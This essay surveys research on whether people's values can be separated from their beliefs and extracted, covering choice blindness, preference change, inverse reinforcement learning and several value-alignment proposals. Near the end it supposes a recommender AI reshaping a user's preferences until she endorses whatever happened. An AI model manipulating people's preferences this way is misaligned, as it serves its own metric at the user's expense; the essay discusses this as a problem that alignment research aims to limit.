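The original choices could still have had a stable source. A person could pick the same face every day because of a lasting taste, yet describe that taste wrongly. People also seem to catch more swaps when the options are familiar or matter to them. In a study that Grassi and colleagues cite, children choosing between well-known brands of chocolate caught about 85% of the swaps.

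### Do people come to like what they choose?

If people learn what they like partly by observing what they choose, choosing something should make them like it more. The psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory predicts this, as does Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, in which people feel uncomfortable about having rejected something good and reduce the discomfort by liking it less. Such an effect would matter to economists because, as *Does choice change preferences?* explains, they use past choices to predict future ones, which is reliable only if the pattern of choice stays stable.

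In 1956 Jack Brehm introduced the standard test. People rate or rank several items, choose between two they like about equally, then rate or rank them all again. For half a century, researchers found that the chosen item tended to rise and the rejected one to fall, and concluded that choosing had changed people's preferences.

Chen and Risen showed in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that this pattern would appear even if nobody's preferences changed. They proved this by assuming only that people's rankings and choices both partly reflect their preferences, and that the rankings contain some error. If someone ranks two posters almost equally and then chooses one, she probably liked that one more all along. Her second ranking is likely to show this because the first was slightly wrong.

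They illustrate the problem with an experiment by Egan, Santos and Bloom on four-year-olds. Suppose a child seems to like A, B and C equally, and picks A over B. The researchers then offer her B or C. If she has even a slight order of preference, her first choice leaves three equally likely orders: A, B, C; A, C, B; and C, A, B. C is ahead of B in two of them, so she should pick B only a third of the time. Children in the experiment picked B 37% of the time, while those who had been given A without choosing picked B 53% of the time. We would expect about this difference even if the children's preferences never changed, so it doesn't show that rejecting B made them like it less.

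To measure the real effect, Chen and Risen had people rank 15 art prints twice and choose between the prints they had first ranked 7th and 9th. Some people made this choice before the second ranking, and others made it afterward. The table shows the number of places the chosen print rose plus the number the rejected print fell.

| Experiment | Chose between the rankings | Chose after both rankings |
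|---|---|---|
| First, 80 people | 2.20 | 1.75 |
| Second, 100 people | 1.94 | 0.94 |

The figures in the right-hand column can't be an effect of choosing, because those people had not yet chosen. In the first experiment, the difference between the groups could easily have been due to chance. In the second, where people knew they would receive the print they chose, the difference was larger but still fell just short of statistical significance.

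Later studies have mostly found a real effect. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, combined four experiments that corrected for the problem and found an effect of 0.26 standard deviations, less than half the 0.61 from an earlier analysis of the traditional method. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and found an effect of 0.40. However, *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* reports no change when participants compared the items directly. Still, the larger analysis makes it likely that choosing has a modest effect on preferences.

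### Changing only the description

Choosing usually involves thinking about the options, and that thinking might change how much a person likes them. To test whether how people describe themselves matters, researchers have to change what people believe they chose and keep everything else the same.

One experiment that Izuma and Murayama review came close to answering this question. Tali Sharot and colleagues told people they were choosing between two holiday destinations whose names would flash up too briefly to read. The screen showed nonsense letters, so the choices could not reflect any preference. Participants later gave higher ratings to the destinations they thought they had chosen, but their ratings didn't change when a computer made the choice. The statistical evidence was weak, and a rating is only another description of what a person values.

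In one experiment with swapped photographs, people who were given the face they had rejected were more likely to choose it the next time, and also rated it as more attractive. Grassi and colleagues suspect that findings like this come from people knowingly changing their minds and then partly forgetting their first choice. That would still be a change in preference, but it would not require anyone to be wrong about what they had chosen.

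Studies of political opinions have produced conflicting results. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, secretly changed Swedish voters' answers to a survey so that they seemed to support the opposing political camp. The voters detected no more than 22% of the changes, and some then changed how they intended to vote. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found no such shift in Argentina. People there were also less confident about altered answers than about their real ones, even when they had not detected the change, so they seem to have kept something of their original opinion.

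People's descriptions of themselves therefore appear to have a limited influence on what they choose, so these descriptions are less separate from the process that drives their choices than the rule agent's note is from the process that drives its own.

### Predicting many values from a few

Ana's colleague can predict that Ana would not want a scorpion in her bedroom, without ever having seen her near one. De Font-Reaulx, a philosopher, is equally confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, would not want one either. He argues that we can make such predictions because human values have a rational structure. People want many things because they expect them to lead to, or protect, other things they want. So an observer who knows someone's more basic wants and beliefs can work out how that person would value outcomes they have never considered.

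He gives a formula for the value of an outcome o:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake, and each xᵢ is something that o makes more or less likely. Impact is the expected value of what follows if o happens, minus the expected value if it doesn't.

His main example is a flu vaccination. Suppose Ana values having flu at −100 and not having it at 0. She believes her risk is 10% without the vaccine and 4% with it. The impact is then −4 − (−10) = 6. If she dislikes the injection itself by 1 unit, getting vaccinated is worth 5 to her. If she learns that she is already immune, the impact drops to 0 and getting vaccinated is worth −1, although she dislikes flu as much as ever.

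The colleague can also reason in the other direction, inferring from Ana's vaccination that she wants to avoid flu, and then that she would rather not sit beside a coughing passenger. A utility function could rank being vaccinated and being free of flu, but it would not record that Ana wants the vaccine because she wants to avoid flu. De Font-Reaulx thinks AI researchers have overlooked this dependence between desires because they usually represent human values with utility functions. He argues that an AI system that represented it could predict how people feel about new technologies or unprecedented disasters, for which there are no past choices to learn from.

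He also says neuroscience overwhelmingly supports the idea that the brain calculates expected value in a common currency. The evidence is much more divided, but his argument doesn't depend on a common currency for every choice. It assumes only that people often want things as a means to something else and adjust when they learn that the means won't work.

But the scorpion is an easy case because nearly everyone wants to stay unharmed. Ana's love of climbing is harder to predict. An observer who knew only that she values her health and her friends' approval might expect her to avoid cliffs. To predict that she loves climbing, the observer would need either the history that gave her this taste or a separate entry for climbing in the list of basic wants. The structure becomes less useful for prediction the more such entries people have.

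If the observer learns the basic wants by asking, a single error in self-description can also lead to many wrong predictions. Suppose Ana opposes government surveillance, but a hidden slip of paper reverses her answer, and she defends the reversed answer by saying that safety matters more than privacy. An observer who took this as one of her basic values would also wrongly expect her to welcome street cameras and searches of her phone.

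The same structure can help an observer catch the error, just as knowing Ben's tastes helped with the anchovies. Suppose Ana answers four questions that set privacy against safety, and each answer has an 80% chance of reflecting what she really wants. Three favour privacy and one favours safety. An observer who started with no view should now be about 94% confident that Ana puts privacy first. But this calculation assumes the errors are independent. If Ana wrongly sees herself as a private person, all of her answers could be wrong in the same way, and asking more questions would make the observer more confident without correcting the mistake.

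In the moral survey, people who had accepted a reversed answer gave coherent arguments for it, including values that would justify it. If they can do this for an opinion they never held, the orderly reasons people give for their real opinions may also come from their skill at reasoning, and their wants could be much less orderly than those reasons suggest.

Predicting choices would be a better test than collecting reasons. Researchers could estimate a few of Ana's basic wants, change one of her beliefs, and see which of her choices change. If she learns that the vaccine doesn't work against this year's flu, she should lose interest in it but still avoid the coughing passenger. If the wants she names are only explanations she makes up afterwards, they should not predict such changes any better than her past choices do.

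## Can values be separated from beliefs and planning, and then extracted?

An observer who changes one of Ana's beliefs to see which of her choices change assumes that her wants stay the same. Philosophers call the general form of this assumption the belief-desire picture. In this picture, people act because they want something and believe that their action will bring it about. Ana goes to the canteen because she wants a hot meal and believes the canteen serves one.

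In 1957 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave an example that others have used to explain how desires differ from beliefs. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on both lists but the basket contains margarine, the shopper should replace the margarine, while the detective should correct his list. A desire is like the shopper's list, and a belief is like the detective's.

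Decision theory makes the same division, representing desires as utilities and beliefs as probabilities. The planning agent at lunchtime kept the two in separate parts. But wanting and believing could be different jobs that the same parts of the mind do.

### When memories share the same connections

In 1990 the philosophers William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued that one plausible kind of brain would have no separate beliefs or desires. Suppose Ana goes to the office on Saturday, and she wants both to collect her coat and to see a colleague there. Their argument starts from the ordinary assumption that it makes sense to ask which reason she actually went for. That assumption requires each belief and desire to be a discrete item that can cause an action while the others do nothing.

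They then described a small artificial neural network trained to judge 16 statements, such as "dogs have fur", as true or false. The network stored everything it had learned in one set of connections, and each judgment used all of them. When they trained a second network on the same statements plus one more, its connection strengths differed from the first network's throughout. Neither network stored the belief that dogs have fur in a separate part. They concluded that if human memory works like this, beliefs and desires as people usually understand them don't exist.

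A value table could be spread out in the same way. Suppose an agent has two connections, with strengths of 7 and 3. It represents a meal as the pattern (1, 1) and a rest as (1, −1), and finds the value of each by multiplying the pattern by the strengths and adding up:

meal: 7 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 10

rest: 7 × 1 + 3 × (−1) = 4

The hungry planning agent's values are 7 and 3, but neither number belongs to the meal or to the rest. If someone cut the second connection, both values would become 7.

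Andy Clark and Paul Smolensky, among others, replied that the separate items are in a network's patterns of activity, not in its individual connections. In the example, subtracting 4 from both strengths leaves 3 and −1, which reduces the meal to 2 and keeps the rest at 4, just as a late breakfast did. So the meal's value can change on its own if the two connections change together. This is easy here because the two patterns don't overlap mathematically, and it would be harder in a network with many patterns. Real brains may do something similar, since researchers recording from monkeys found value, choice and expected outcome along separate dimensions of activity in the same region.

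Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel answered the point about causes in 1994. They described a network in which one stored item helped to produce an answer while another, stored in the same connections, did not. Daniel Dennett defends beliefs and desires differently. He regards them as patterns in people's behaviour that others use to predict what they will do, so they need not be separate causes. His view preserves everyday talk about wants, but it doesn't support the idea of a value module, which would have to drive choice.

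The argument is also weaker against a value module than against individual desires. A module could hold all of Ana's wants mixed together, with no connection belonging to any one of them, and still be separate from what she knows about canteens. The argument would rule out a separate module only if the same connections held both her wants and her beliefs. The 1990 network can't show whether they do, because it stored only facts and made no choices.

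### Do people's distinctions already contain values?

A person's wants might also lie partly in how she divides up her options. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz imagines a woman, Masha, who grew up keeping Jewish religious law and later became an atheist. Masha no longer thinks or feels that mixing meat and dairy matters. But when she plans lunch, she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy, and she still counts her days from sunset. If she asked "spicy or not spicy?" instead, she might eat something else. Aronowitz thinks Masha still partly values her old way of life.

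Aronowitz calls the set of distinctions that a person plans with a state space. Nobody can consider every detail of the world, so everyone has to lump possibilities together, and how they do so affects what they choose. In another of her examples, Hamza is buying windows and always picks the option that is best for birds. Suppose the windows he can afford kill these numbers of birds a year:

| | Transparent coating | Visible coating |
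|---|---|---|
| Single-pane | 9 | 2 |
| Double-pane | 8 | 1 |

If Hamza asks himself "single or double?", he compares averages of 5.5 and 4.5 birds killed and orders double-pane windows. The shop may send him windows that kill eight birds. If he had asked "transparent or visible?", he would have got windows that kill one or two. He knows all four figures and cares equally about birds in both cases, so his wants and beliefs don't determine which windows he buys.

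Someone who believes in a separate store of wants could say that such distinctions only serve the wants. Aronowitz accepts this for some artificial agents. A designer can score each simplified picture of a problem by the expected utility of the best plan made with it, minus a penalty for the effort of using it. For a robot finding its way through a hedge maze, a floor plan might lead to a route worth 9 with a penalty of 1, and a three-dimensional model to a route worth 9.5 with a penalty of 4. The floor plan scores higher, 8 against 5.5. A robot that trimmed the hedges would need a picture that included their heights. In both cases, the designer can work out the right picture from the goal, so the picture adds no values of its own.

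People's distinctions have other sources. Nearly everyone treats going indoors as the start of a new event. In one experiment that Aronowitz cites, French speakers watching videos were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when someone changed direction, because French tends to use a new verb for the change. Past values may be another source, as they are for Masha, although Aronowitz knows of no experiment on this. Redrawing all their distinctions whenever their values changed would also take people a lot of work, because they would have to translate their memories too. Aronowitz concludes that the distinctions are part of what a person values. Masha is therefore ambivalent, and could resolve the conflict by changing either her distinctions or her stated values.

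The evidence supports the claim that people's distinctions don't simply follow from their current wants, but it gives less support to the claim that the distinctions are themselves wants. French speakers presumably don't care more about changes of direction. Hamza would probably be annoyed to learn what he had overlooked, which suggests a mistake rather than a second set of values. Masha's case is less clear. Her old question would look like a habit if she could switch to "spicy or not spicy?" without any sense of loss, and more like something she cared about if she felt uneasy and kept returning to it.

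The argument also affects the transfer test. An AI system would have to copy both Hamza's concern for birds and the questions he asks in order to buy what he buys, but it would help him more if it left the questions out. If Aronowitz is right about Masha, however, leaving out her questions would lose part of what she values.

### Can a preference be a kind of prediction?

In predictive-processing accounts, wants are not a separate category. According to these accounts, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce the error, either by revising the prediction or by acting to make it come true. In active inference, a version developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, a thirsty person expects to be drinking and reaches for water to make that expectation come true.

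The theory writes the utility of an outcome as the logarithm of how strongly the brain expects it:

U(o) = ln P(o)

If Ana expects a meal with probability 0.73 and a rest with probability 0.27, their utilities are about −0.3 and −1.3, so the meal is better by 1. Any finite list of utilities can be turned into probabilities like these, so the theory can reproduce the planning agent's preferences, but it also gives extra credit to actions that provide information.

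But Ana's expectation of a meal can't behave like her other predictions. When she reads that the canteen is shut, she should stop predicting a meal there, but she will still want one. If the 0.73 fell as evidence against a meal built up, a person who had gone hungry for a week would lose interest in food. Critics also ask why a person whose brain only avoided surprises wouldn't sit in a dark, quiet room. Friston and his colleagues reply that bodies have built-in expectations, such as being warm and fed, which a person who stayed in the dark room would soon violate.

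That reply works, but an expectation that drives action and doesn't change in response to evidence is like the shopper's list. It does the same job as the set-points in the theory that reward is a return to balance. So these accounts still need a value signal, which they treat as a special kind of expectation.

They would make that signal harder to extract, though, because wants and forecasts would have the same format. For example, someone convinced she will fail an exam may stop studying and fail as a result. An observer who treated every strong expectation as a want would conclude that she wanted to fail.

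### Many wants fit the same behaviour

Even if people have wants and a planner, an observer still has to tell them apart. In AI research, the usual method is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the reward function that best explains what a person does. It normally assumes that people choose what is best for them, apart from random errors. But people also make systematic errors, so an observer would have to infer both their wants and their biases. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer can't separate the two from behaviour alone.

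In Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, a reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation. A planner p is any rule, however biased, that turns a reward function into a policy, written p(R). They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so watching for longer can't help.

The observer now looks for a planner and a reward function that together produce the policy. For any policy and any reward function, such a planner exists, because a planner can produce that policy whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

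For example, the table gives three explanations of the planning agent's behaviour at lunchtime. It lists the value of going left first, then the value of going right.

| Situation | Rational planner, picks the higher value | Anti-rational planner, picks the lower value | Indifferent planner, follows a list of rules | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry, canteen open | 8, 3.6 | −8, −3.6 | 0, 0 | left |
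| Full, canteen open | 1.6, 3.6 | −1.6, −3.6 | 0, 0 | right |
| Hungry, canteen shut | 0, 3.6 | 0, −3.6 | 0, 0 | right |

In the first explanation, the agent likes meals and rests and is good at getting them. In the second, it hates both and always does what it hates most. In the third, it wants nothing and has a separate rule for each situation. Feeding the agent until it was full or closing the canteen exposed an agent with only one rule. But these tests can't distinguish the three explanations, because all three predict the same behavior in them.

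The differences matter to anyone who wants to help the agent, because an AI system that accepted the second explanation would try to keep the agent away from food. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the system does, there is a reward function it can't rule out under which its behavior is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

### Does the simplest explanation win?

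Scientists often choose the simplest of several rival explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, so this program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself.

The indifferent explanation comes close to this minimum because it consists of the policy and a reward of zero. So does an explanation in which a person gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does and always picks the largest reward. That explanation would count her as perfectly rational, even if a social security number had just changed what she would pay for wine. The anti-rational explanation is about as long as the correct one, since it only adds two minus signs, one for the wants and one for the planner.

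To complete the argument, Armstrong and Mindermann need to show that a sensible explanation is much longer than the shortest one. They argue that it would have to specify in detail which choices are biased and by how much. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, so those details don't seem to follow from the policy. But they call this step a conjecture. Their other results depend on a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could design a language in which the correct explanation was the shortest.

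One objection to the conjecture is that if Ana's behaviour really comes from wants and a planner, the shortest program for her behaviour may contain both. The indifferent explanation would then have to contain them too, hidden inside its rules, and would be slightly longer than the correct one. Defenders of the conjecture can answer that a program only has to predict what Ana does, and that marking where her wants end and her planner begins would take extra information. Neither side has shown what the shortest program for a person's behaviour looks like.

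A comment on *Learning human preferences*, an online essay by Armstrong, gives an example in which separating out preferences does make a description simpler. When hockey teams switch ends, each starts to attack the opposite goal. An observer who had described a team's aim separately would have to change only that, instead of rewriting a whole description of where its players skate. However, even if the simplest description of a person has several parts, none of them need match what people mean by preferences.

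Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest replacing simplicity with resource rationality, the idea that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. Habits, for example, save the time and effort of planning. An observer who assumed this would reject the anti-rational explanation, because carefully planning how to get what you hate is a poor use of time. This seems a sensible way to narrow down the possibilities, but it doesn't refute the theorem. It adds the "normative assumption" that Armstrong and Mindermann say is missing, an assumption about people that observation alone can't establish.

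People must make such assumptions about one another all the time, since they often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational. In another essay with the main title *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) stresses that the theorem is no reason to think that wants are unknowable. In his optimistic scenario, researchers give an AI system a few labelled examples, such as "anchoring is a bias", and the system can then learn the rest from psychology papers and novels.

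In his pessimistic scenario, a few examples are not enough because biases and preferences are too alike. Offering more for wine after seeing a high number has much the same form as offering more for wine that tastes better. The brain may also use the same machinery for both. Moral judgments about purity, for instance, draw on disgust. Reading more wouldn't be enough, because the system would already need to understand preferences to tell sincere sentences from exaggerations or lies.

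### What the brain's structure would add

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about behaviour, so looking inside the head might help. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Bob can beat it only if he holds two particular cards, but he has been betting confidently. Alice may want to win the money, or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win. She calls, matching his bet so that they compare hands.

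Alice may have called because the cards suggested she would probably win and she wants the money, or because Bob's manner suggested she would probably lose and she wants to lose. Anyone who could read the procedure in her head would see whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour, and whether it led her to call when her chance of winning was above 50% or below it.

This works only if the observer knows that a quantity in Alice's head stands for her chance of winning. Nobody has labelled the quantities in a brain, as a programmer might label those in a computer program. *Learning human preferences* therefore distinguishes between knowing what an agent would do, knowing its internal mechanism, and knowing which parts of the mechanism are beliefs and which are preferences. A complete wiring diagram gives only the mechanism. If two boxes in the diagram have the same connections, an observer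 could swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" without changing anything else.

Armstrong proposes adding assumptions until only one labelling makes sense. One such assumption is that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. This fits personal values, which people rank in much the same order 12 years later. It doesn't fit hunger, which can disappear in half an hour, or the belief that fire is hot, which lasts a lifetime.

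Biology can provide better labels for bodily needs. The rats that approached the salt lever were short of salt, and most of them also made liking movements. These facts support calling the change a want without relying on the choice itself, which an observer could also explain by saying that the rats hated salt even more and were drawn to what they hated. This still assumes that what restores an animal's body is normally good for it, but few people would dispute that.

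Fairness and achievement have no known counterpart to a salt deficiency. Brain recordings alone also don't show whether a signal stands for good or bad. A cell that fires more for a bigger drink of juice could represent how good the drink is or, if the animal were anti-rational and chose what it disliked, how bad. Researchers read the signal as "good" because they assume that monkeys choose what they like. That assumption is safe for juice but less safe for an addict's drug use or a patient's refusal of food.

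One commenter on the essay raises the more basic doubt that preferences may not correspond to any part of the mechanism and may only be a way for onlookers to interpret it. The reply accepts that preferences are an interpretation but suggests that they may turn out to be a natural one. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* contrasts Dennett, who attributes beliefs and desires to people in order to predict what they will do, with Armstrong, who wants to find out what people prefer so that someone can satisfy those preferences. The description that best predicts people's behavior may therefore not be the best one for helping them.

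### Proposals that don't begin with a finished value table

Some AI researchers keep wants and beliefs separate and try to model the beliefs better. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) address the problem that people may misjudge what an advanced AI system has done. Suppose Ana approves a computer program because she wrongly thinks it passed its tests. A system that ignored her mistake might infer that she likes faulty programs. Lang and Forré propose modelling what the evaluator believes in order to interpret her feedback. This requires her values and beliefs to contribute separately to her answers, but it doesn't require a physically separate part of the brain for values.

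*Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* summarises Armstrong's own plan for building a utility function from "partial preferences". These are simple comparisons between two things, each tied to the mental model the person was using at the time. Some are about other preferences, such as a wish to care less about money. The plan sorts the partial preferences into levels and combines them from the top down. It doesn't require people to have a complete table of values in their heads, only comparisons that mean something in their own context. The finished utility function would depend partly on the rules for combining the preferences, so researchers would not simply have read it out of a person.

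Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who think people construct preferences from reasons and values, propose a model with three stages. Suppose someone is deciding whether to stay in a democracy where she risks severe poverty or move to a richer country without political freedom. She first evaluates each option separately for freedom and for security. She then tries to weigh freedom against security, which may leave her without a preference. Finally, she acts on whatever ordering she has reached. Habits can bypass some of these stages.

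This model replaces the single value table with many evaluation procedures and has no fixed common currency. It separates evaluation from the final decision but not from knowledge of the world. To judge whether an action is helpful, for example, a person has to work out what someone else is trying to do and whether the action gets them closer to it. Philosophers call concepts like helpfulness "thick" because they combine description with evaluation. An AI system that used this model would therefore have to copy much of what Ana understands as well as what she wants.

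Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align an AI system with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and would have the people it affects agree on those standards. They don't think a system should simply maximise one person's preferences, even if a model like this captured them perfectly. On this view, extracting values is less important, though an assistant still has to understand what its user wants.

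Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, apply similar ideas to companies, markets and governments as well as AI. They point out that someone who puts her career before her relationships makes the same choices whether the reason is ambition or pressure from others. A ranking of her options doesn't record which reason she has, or that she values honesty because it makes trust possible. They want "thick models of value" that keep such reasons and distinguish lasting values from tastes, fads and addictions. If a user asks for help with his health, for instance, the system should find out whether he wants a long life or an energetic and joyful one.

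One approach that Edelman and colleagues list treats values as policies for directing attention, which is close to Aronowitz's view that people's distinctions are part of what they value. This work doesn't depend on the brain keeping values in a separate part, but it does assume that people can tell their values from their other motives well enough to describe them, or at least to recognise a good description. The choice blindness experiments are a reason for caution, because many people defended moral opinions they had never given. Edelman and colleagues also describe work on thick models as still mostly theoretical.

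In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) move furthest from the idea of extracting a finished set of values. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and broad values. All four change over time, partly because of the technology people use. A video service that recommends music may turn a casual listener into a devoted fan over a weekend. If an AI system helps create the preferences it is supposed to satisfy, satisfying them doesn't show that it has served the person well. Kanwal and Tran therefore want to govern how AI systems influence preferences as they form.

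Their mathematical sketch tracks the state of the world x, the person's preferences θ and her beliefs b. At each step, all three change together:

(x, θ, b) at time t + 1 ~ P( · | x, θ, b, a, m at time t)

Here, a is what the AI system does, m is how it presents information and choices, and ~ means that the new values are drawn from the probabilities on the right. The system should improve the person's well-being within limits. One is on how much conflict it may create between the layers of her preferences, for instance by encouraging her to work such long hours for her family that she never sees them. Another is that, looking back from the end, she would still endorse everything that happened.

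A system could meet the second requirement by changing her until she approved of whatever had happened, so Kanwal and Tran also want to limit how far it may shift her preferences. To enforce that limit, someone has to tell a change in her preferences (θ) from a change in her beliefs (b). The equation gives the two separate symbols, but Kanwal and Tran accept that neither can be observed directly and that the system must infer both from what people do and say. Suppose Ana stops watching political videos after a month with a new recommendation system. She may care less about politics, or she may have decided that the videos are unreliable. The limit applies only in the first case, but her viewing record is the same in both.
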